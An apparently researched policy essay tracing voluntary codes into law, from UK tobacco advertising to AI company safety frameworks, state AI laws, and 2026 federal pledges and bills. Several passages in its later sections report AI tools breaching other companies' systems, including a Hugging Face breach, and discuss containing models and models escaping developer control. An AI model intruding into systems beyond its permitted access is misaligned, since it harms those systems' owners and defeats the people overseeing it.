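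Negotiations gave tobacco companies a reason to meet health officials more regularly than any other group could. Cairney and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, Baggott, who thought the industry "enjoyed almost a veto power over policy". The health department had little influence over the Treasury, which depended on revenue from tobacco. Tobacco taxes provided 16% of government revenue in 1950, 8% in the 1960s and 3.6% in 1996.

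Supporters of a ban made little progress in government or Parliament. ASH reports that Sir George Young, a junior health minister, lost his post in 1981 after it became clear that he would campaign for a ban. Opponents could easily obstruct bills by individual MPs. When Barron's bill came up for debate on 13 May 1994, opponents had tabled more than 100 new clauses and amendments, according to an MP quoted in Hansard (1994). Sackville announced the new agreement the same day.

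Defenders of the agreements also had evidence. The share of British adults who smoked fell from 46% in 1974 to about 34% in 1985. In a debate on an earlier government bill (Hansard, 2001), the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne said that smoking had fallen by nearly 40% between 1970 and 1997, when the government relied largely on voluntary agreements. However, taxes and health campaigns could explain much of the fall. Milburn's figures have a similar weakness. He blamed advertising for a rise in smoking among 11- to 15-year-olds between 1988 and 1996, but the share who smoked then fell from 13% to 10% before any ban.

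### Medical evidence, elections and Europe

Medical evidence helps explain why Britain wanted to control tobacco, but not why it waited until 2002 to ban tobacco advertising. British researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Royal College of Physicians had called for restrictions on advertising in 1962. Evidence about advertising itself came later, in 1992, when the health department's chief economic adviser, Clive Smee, studied four countries that had banned tobacco advertising (Norway, Finland, Canada and New Zealand) and found that consumption had fallen by at least 4%. The Conservative government published this research but still chose another voluntary agreement in 1994.

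The change of government in 1997 explains the timing better. Labour came to power promising a ban, having drawn the opposite conclusion to the previous government from much the same record of voluntary agreements. But a Labour government had rejected a ban in 1968, mainly because it feared losing working-class support, and the party did not pass one in the 1970s either. Cairney and colleagues therefore call the effect of party "highly-qualified". By 1997 tobacco provided less revenue, health groups were better organised, and Labour could point to 26 years of agreements to argue for a law.

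European law seems to have delayed the British ban more than it caused it. Labour first tried to ban advertising through a European directive agreed in 1998. The industry won a court order in 1999 blocking the British regulations, and the European Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2000. The government then introduced its own bill, which ran out of time before the 2001 election. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reintroduced it in the House of Lords, and it became law in November 2002. Britain therefore passed its ban when European law no longer required one, and the ban went further than the later European one.

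The act banned advertising in the press, on posters and by direct mail, with limited exceptions in shops. Most of the ban took effect in the first half of 2003, according to *Tobacco advertising*, an explainer from Politics.co.uk. It also covered sponsorship, though Milburn planned to give British events until July 2003 and global ones until October 2006 to find other funding.

The failed agreements probably helped make the ban this broad, because they showed how firms could use sport to get around restrictions on television. However, MPs had already voted for a ban on cigarette advertising in 1972, and other countries had shown that a broad ban was possible. The agreements seem to have delayed the law much more than they changed its content.

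The American code had at least as poor a record, but it did not lead to a similar ban. The 1970 act prevented states from trying stricter rules that Congress might later have copied. The American constitution also protects advertising more strongly. During the 2002 debate, a British opponent of the bill reported a US Supreme Court judge's remark on the radio that American law would not allow such a ban.

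## How company safety frameworks were written into state and European AI law

The safety policies of AI companies have influenced legislation much more than the American tobacco code, none of whose terms reached the statutes that followed it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and two years later California required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. New York and Illinois then copied most of California's text.

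### What the companies promised

A frontier AI safety framework explains what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. It usually covers a few severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework also describes how the developer tests for these abilities, which safeguards it will add and who decides whether to release the model.

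Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy reserved for that level of risk.

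Both companies had already made promises to the US government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven companies agreed to eight commitments in July 2023 and that nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were openly interim.

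At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers also promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that the commitments were light-touch because of negotiations with the firms in the weeks before the summit.

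### How well firms kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

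A company may have kept a commitment and still missed a point, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required firms to publish anything, and firms have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some signatories develop few models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Other scores may be too high, because the search covered everything firms had done since the beginning of 2023, including work they had started before making the commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public information does not show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

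Outside reviewers have been at least as critical of how developers have handled the Seoul commitments. CSIS cites a tracker by the watchdog group the Midas Project that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

California's legislature took a similar view of voluntary reporting. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law, includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice. The legislature also found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. This is unusually direct evidence of codification, because lawmakers recorded in the statute that they were building on a voluntary practice.

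### From a vetoed bill to three similar laws

California's first attempt went well beyond the companies' policies. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after the first frameworks but before the Seoul summit. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to hire outside auditors, and created a state board to oversee the system.

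Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and appointed a group of experts to study the subject. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, which lawmakers then passed as an amendment. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the act's whole text, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois came third when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

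The European Union worked in the opposite order, passing its law first. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Independent experts then wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains in detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. This is a form of co-regulation, although the industry advised on the code instead of writing it.

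The table compares the main clauses. The last column shows whether each clause came from voluntary practice or from lawmakers, and where lawmakers later dropped it.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE (2026 text) | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Before training | Must write and follow one | Same as California | Same, from 2028 | Required | Taken from voluntary practice |
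| Publication | Redacted copy | Redactions allowed; reasons for changes within 30 days | Same | Same, from 2028 | Full text to regulator; public summary where needed | Taken from voluntary practice |
| Risk assessment | Before release | Summary published by release | Same | Same | Before release | Taken from voluntary practice |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Added |
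| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for safety staff | None | Yes, for safety staff | Basic measures, alongside existing EU law | Added; dropped in New York |
| Third-party audits | Annual | None | None | Annual, from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Added; dropped in California and New York |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | None | None | None | None | Added, then dropped |
| Coverage of main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | From 10^25 operations, or named by the regulator | Added |

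The three state laws share much of their wording. Each lists the same ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company. The 2026 amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, but the two still differ slightly. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026). New York's wording makes it slightly easier for an enforcer to act against a vague framework.

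Summaries of the Illinois law also need checking against the statute. CSIS says developers have 15 days to report an incident, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows only 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027, but only some requirements, such as filing a disclosure statement, apply then. The framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

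### What changed on the way into law

The best-known number in these laws, a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model, came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not from the companies. The states adopted it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about 15 between the American and EU thresholds. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so the true counts are probably higher.

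Lawmakers also narrowed some clauses as SB 53 moved through the legislature. In the July 2025 version, any unauthorised access to a model's weights counted as a critical safety incident, but in the enacted version it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition. Developers therefore generally do not have to report the theft of a powerful model's weights as an incident if nobody has yet been hurt. A framework must still describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, but firms had shown less public evidence of progress on that promise than on any other.

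The original RAISE bill treated such thefts more strictly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March of that year, required developers to report the theft of weights within 72 hours if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also capped the penalty for a first violation at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, which would have been $25 million for a developer that had spent $500 million. The text that takes effect in 2027 caps it at $1 million. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million in New York and Illinois, while California's limit is $1 million for every violation. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

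The states codified the paperwork of the Seoul commitments more fully than the promise to hold back a dangerous model. At Seoul, developers had pledged not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The original RAISE bill would similarly have banned the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but its sponsors lost that clause, and neither California's law nor Illinois's has one. Congress had made a similar choice with the chemical industry's security code, adopting the assessments but leaving out the duty to consider safer processes.

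Other clauses went beyond voluntary practice. The White House commitments mentioned sharing information with governments but set no deadline for reporting an incident. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments protected whistleblowers. California now forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's original bill had similar protections, but they were removed before Hochul negotiated the final changes, since they were already missing when Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compared the two states' laws in October.

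### The clause that kept coming back

SB 1047 required annual third-party audits, but SB 53 initially left them out. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed adding annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The 5 September version of the bill, described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), no longer included the audits. It only requires developers to explain how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. CSIS blames industry opposition for the weakness of such clauses in California and New York. Eight business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, were still on record as opposing the bill on 9 September, even though the audits had been dropped.

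In New York, the March 2025 bill would have required large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The final law does not include this requirement. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law became milder than the version passed in June after pressure from the technology industry.

Illinois's SB 315 then reused New York's abandoned clause almost word for word. It also keeps the rules that a newly covered developer has 90 days before the duty begins and that a developer must keep the audit report for five years after it withdraws a model. SB 1047, which never became law, had used similar language, so the Illinois clause probably descends from it. A text in the Massachusetts Legislature has nearly the same clause.

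Illinois strengthened the clause in several ways. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, apart from the auditor's fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors must see unredacted documents and employ or hire people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. They must describe any material departures from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

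The industry helped shape this version as well as opposing it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Negotiating how an audit would work seems to have been easier than deciding whether to require one.

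An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Responsible Care and the children's privacy programmes. It can therefore look for a lenient auditor, though it cannot pay extra for a favourable report.

The EU code instead requires outside experts to evaluate the model itself, so a developer could fully comply with its own framework and still learn that its model is dangerous. The code exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or who cannot find suitable evaluators. Companies complained that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped lead the drafting, replied that firms should not "grade their own homework".

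### How a duty to follow one's own framework works

The three states leave the choice of thresholds and safeguards to each large developer, which publishes them and then has to comply with them. If it doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

California added the duty to comply late in the drafting of SB 53. The July 2025 version required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol. By September, lawmakers had added the words "comply with", which made companies' promises more clearly enforceable. In the same period, they removed the independent check on whether companies kept those promises, so the attorney general now has to learn of a breach some other way, for instance from a whistleblower.

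Writing company frameworks into law has clear advantages. A company that ignores its framework now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity, and a large developer can be penalised for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Companies can still change their methods as the technology changes, which would be difficult under a statute full of technical rules. Lawmakers also avoid having to decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which experts still disagree about.

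Legally requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks makes specific promises riskier for them than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for at least four weeks before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Both release a model after two weeks of testing. The first has broken the law, while the second has probably complied, even if its testing was worse. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to make its promise vaguer.

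Several things limit the incentive to write vaguer frameworks. A framework must address all ten topics, New York requires detail, and the state's new AI office can write rules to implement the law. Customers, employees and investors may also want specific promises, even if lawyers advise against them. Finally, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law gives developers only a modest reason either to become vaguer or to comply.

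A more serious problem is that a developer changes the standard whenever it revises its framework. The state laws let a company weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company could even adopt a weaker rule, act on it immediately and tell the public up to 30 days later.

Anthropic provided an early test in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, by publishing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. The third version dropped this unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful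 competitors continued. It also added promises, including regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of those reports.

SB 53 did not prevent this change. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company would have had to publish and explain the new version, which it did anyway. The attorney general could then have enforced only the new text. The promise to pause would have been binding from January until the revision, so it would not have applied to a future model that triggered it.

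California's law probably bound Anthropic to its Frontier Compliance Framework, not to the revised Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had published the framework in December 2025 to meet the state's requirements, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This arrangement lets a company make ambitious promises without risking a penalty each time it falls short, but it also means that the strongest promises may never become law. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents, so Anthropic could not lawfully pretend to follow a policy it had abandoned.

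Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find security weaknesses in software. It gave access to a limited set of vetted organisations instead. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this, and that another company might have decided differently. Releasing such a model would break the state laws only if the developer's own framework required it to withhold the model.

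### Why the laws look so much alike

The three state laws are closer to one case of codification than three, because New York and Illinois largely copied California. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that legislators independently found company frameworks to be the best starting point. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had encouraged copying by describing the law as a blueprint for other states. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the other bills quickly became more like SB 53 once it was law.

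Overlap among the people involved may explain why California's law resembles the companies' policies in the first place, which copying does not. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write the report that Newsom commissioned and was a vice-chair for the code's section on transparency. He also helped score the White House commitments. The same few developers commented on drafts in both places, and Anthropic proposed its own transparency framework for legislators while the state bills were under discussion.

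This overlap makes it hard to say who influenced whom. Experts outside the companies had argued for testing and thresholds before any state legislated, and these ideas might have become law even if no company had adopted them. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", in which governments and companies drew on the same ideas at the same time. That account fits the general content of the laws better than their form. Experts could have recommended common safety standards or a licence for each model, but California's lawmakers made each company's own document the standard. Their finding about voluntary frameworks shows that existing practice was at least one reason.

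The other main explanation is the veto of SB 1047, which showed Wiener that a bill with a shutdown duty, a new regulator and a ban on risky releases could pass the legislature and still be vetoed. Without those parts, the remaining requirements were close to what companies were already doing. SB 53's supporters argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

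But Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain the content of SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and limited its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It did follow the recommendations of his expert group, so the veto probably mattered more as an indication of what he would sign than as an explanation of his objections.

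The veto and the voluntary frameworks probably both shaped California's later transparency law. The veto made it unlikely that the state would soon adopt anything as strict as SB 1047, and the frameworks gave lawmakers a ready alternative. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a different transparency law or none at all. It is less likely that SB 1047 would have become law, because it failed for political reasons largely unrelated to whether companies already had safety policies. Those policies may still have helped the bill's opponents argue that a stricter law was unnecessary.

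Illinois shows that later laws could go beyond this starting point. Its legislators kept California's framework clause almost unchanged and added the audits that California had rejected. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that they did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The legislators also tried to protect the audit requirement from weaker federal rules. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

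## What the federal AI pledges of 2026 may do to the law now being drafted

In autumn 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first company safety framework, researchers worried about AI disagreed over whether such policies would help governments regulate AI or give them an excuse not to. The three state laws have settled part of that argument. The rest depends on Congress, where members spent much of 2026 drafting bills while the largest developers made new promises to the White House.

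### The argument of 2023

Paul Christiano, a researcher helping to refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, thought they would make effective regulation more likely. He did not see them as a replacement for it, because some companies would never adopt such a policy, nobody would properly oversee those that did, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

His case rested on what the policies would do in the meantime. They would show legislators what careful developers already did, give companies experience with procedures that a law would need, and make it more respectable to say that a dangerous model might require a pause. Once a company had published its policy, critics could point to specific weaknesses and press the company to fix them.

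All this depends on what would have happened without the policies. Christiano believed the likely alternative was less action, and wrote that he would have serious reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He said he was not a policy expert, but that people who knew more about policy broadly agreed with him.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) urged governments not to rely on scaling policies. These policies let a company keep developing a model until tests show that it is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show beforehand that their plans are safe. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, and nobody can make it keep its word. The policies of the time even let a company abandon its limits if it thought a less careful competitor posed an unacceptable risk.

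Their other objections were technical. Developers did not know what safeguards the most capable models would need, did not have to specify what they would do if they found that a model was dangerous, and tested only for dangers that somebody had anticipated.

Miotti and Wasil wanted a worldwide ban on training models with more than 10^24 computing operations, except at a single international institution. The main duties in the state laws begin at 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit in the proposed ban.

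Another critic, who worked on AI standards, feared that governments would copy the policies. Nuclear regulators set a limit on how likely an accident can be, such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The scaling policies contained no such figure, so a company could pass all its own tests without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable. This critic wanted developers to state in each policy that governments should not adopt it as law. Others called the approach regulatory capture, because it would let companies keep building larger models under rules they had written themselves.

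### Which premises events have tested

Christiano was right that legislators would use existing practice to justify a law. California's legislature did so when it cited the developers' frameworks in SB 53. There is less support for his hope that the policies would make a pause more likely, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

The critics were largely right about the template. California, New York and Illinois all let developers choose their own thresholds, and none requires a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. But the states partly answered the objection about enforcement, because they can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework.

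These results conflict less than the original arguments did. A voluntary policy can make a law more likely but also weaker, in which case both sides are partly right. Christiano was mainly concerned with whether effective regulation would arrive at all, and the critics with whether it would be good enough.

His assumption about what California would have passed without the frameworks is the hardest to check. The federal pledges allow a slightly better test, because bills were already pending in Congress when the companies made the most important pledges.

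### The June order and the secret tests

The federal measures began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but it abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within 60 days, the agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could volunteer to:

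- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- help choose those partners, who would use early access to improve cybersecurity, especially for critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day of access would still fit the description.

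The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other official permission to release a model. This limits what agencies can do under that part of the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the order may make one easier to design. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the order builds "significant institutional architecture" despite being voluntary in form. If Congress later wanted compulsory testing, the NSA would already have a test and staff who knew how to run it.

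The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI safety tests were ready, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official gave no immediate details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). As of 10 September, it had still not published the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

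Secrecy makes it hard for legislators to build on the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations told Trump that members of Congress needed full access to the framework while they worked to "codify guardrails". The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to publish the standards and explain how the process worked.

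The letter also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. When lobbying on a bill, those companies would know which tests were practical and how much they cost, while smaller developers and most members of Congress would not. Christiano had expected voluntary policies to help regulation partly because outsiders could read and criticise them. Outsiders cannot do this with a secret framework, although it may still give officials useful experience.

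### The September accord and its December dates

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made broader promises at a White House meeting with Trump. News reports call the document they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

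The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to independent assessments and to progress reviews by an independent board committee. The accord set no dates for these commitments.

The dates came in December, after the companies met a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in the place of xAI:

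| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

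These promises are easier to check than the September ones, but most of them concern preparations. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December has met that deadline, even if the auditor never examines a model, because the companies set no date for finishing an audit. The last promise is weaker still because it only commits companies to aim to hold a meeting.

The accord has no penalty for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. A false public statement about an audit might still break consumer protection law or one of the state AI laws, but missing a deadline and admitting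 it probably would not.

Companies can also be sued over the harm that the accord is meant to prevent. OpenAI is facing a class action in California over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs' case does not depend on any voluntary promise. Duball reports that they rely on a state law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence.

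### Where the pledges and the bills overlap

Members of Congress were already working on these subjects before the accord. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

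On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the bill's main requirements, which are heavier for larger developers. The requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents that describe a model and how its developer tested it).

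Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The table sets the 2026 pledges beside the nearest clauses in the two bills:

| Subject | Federal pledges of 2026 | Nearest proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories, or any developer that volunteers for testing | FRONTIER Act: frontier developers, with duties that depend on size |
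| Safety controls | A roadmap and minimum internal standards | FRONTIER Act: a risk-management framework and model cards |
| Outside checks | Hire an auditor | FRONTIER Act: independent audits. Anthropic's draft: periodic evaluations by bodies registered with the Commerce Department |
| Reporting danger | No commitment in the December list | FRONTIER Act: developers report serious incidents. Anthropic's draft: evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
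| Blocking a model | No power to do so | Anthropic's draft: the government can block a model in defined emergencies |
| State laws | No effect | FRONTIER Act: uniform national standards. Anthropic's draft: some state laws overridden |

The FRONTIER Act's requirements for safety controls and outside checks would make a pledge binding. They would also apply to large developers that did not sign the accord, because a developer's duties would depend on its size instead of its consent. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, are not among the six signatories.

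Incident reports go beyond the December promises, although state laws already require them. A power to block a model has no precedent in the federal pledges. The companies agreed only to let the government examine some models early, and the June order specifically avoided requiring them to get permission.

The FRONTIER Act proposed independent audits two months before the companies promised in the accord to hire auditors, and Illinois had already made audits compulsory from 2028. The companies were probably responding to legislators on this point, or both were responding to the same criticism. This order of events suggests that if Congress passes an audit requirement in 2027, the accord will not be its source, even though it will look like it.

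The accord's promise to stop models from hacking has a similar history. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The companies made their promise five weeks later, and the breach is enough to explain both the promise and the proposed language.

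The pledge could still influence the details of an audit law. By the time Congress votes, the six companies may have a year's experience with auditors and firm views on what an audit should include. If their contracts limit auditors to checking paperwork, legislators may hear that this is normal for an AI audit. If auditors also test the models, companies will find it harder to argue that a law requiring such tests is impractical. Christiano had this kind of influence in mind, but it can produce a weak law as easily as a strong one.

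### What happens to the state laws

A federal law that overrides state rules could leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now. If Congress had enacted the three-year override at the beginning of 2027, it would have lasted until the beginning of 2030. Assuming it covered the Illinois law, the state could not have enforced its audit requirement for the requirement's first two years.

The override in the June draft would at least have expired unless Congress extended it, and states could then have enforced their laws again. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that it would have applied only to certain state AI laws. The effect of the final law therefore depends largely on which state laws it overrides and what federal duties replace them. Equally strict federal audits would extend the Illinois requirement to the whole country, but if the accord replaced the Illinois audits,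 a promise to hire an auditor would take the place of a legal duty to complete and publish an audit.

The accord gives supporters of an override a new argument, because they can point to a national arrangement that six leading developers have already accepted. But the wish to limit state regulation came before the pledges. Supporters were already seeking an override, and according to Pillsbury, the Justice Department had already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

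### A company's proposals as a draft law

Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest federal example of a company trying to turn its own ideas into law. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been recommending to federal and state lawmakers since June.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny reports that Politico thought the wording resembled that of California's laws. But California uses such definitions to decide what developers must assess and report, so using them to limit when the government may intervene is a considerable change.

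The word "imminent" could exclude serious cases. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model would help a competent biologist develop a weapon in about a year. The weapon could kill thousands, and the harm is foreseeable, but a court might decide that it is not imminent. The government would then have to wait, even though blocking the model is most useful before anyone has begun developing a weapon.

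The reporting deadline has a gap too. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. On a literal reading, an evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a ten-week assessment could wait another nine weeks to report it. The developer may act sooner, but this kind of law is meant for cases where it doesn't.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later. He adds that the draft arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The likely reason is that if a statute lists the situations in which the government may block a model, a court may decide that the government cannot do so in any others.

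The draft has some merit, since it is clearly stricter than the pledges. It would give the government an explicit power that neither the June order nor the accord contains, and it would require outside evaluations by law. Companies could pay their evaluators, but not on condition of a favourable result. Hashim, however, is comparing the draft with the law that Congress might otherwise pass, which is a more important but less certain comparison.

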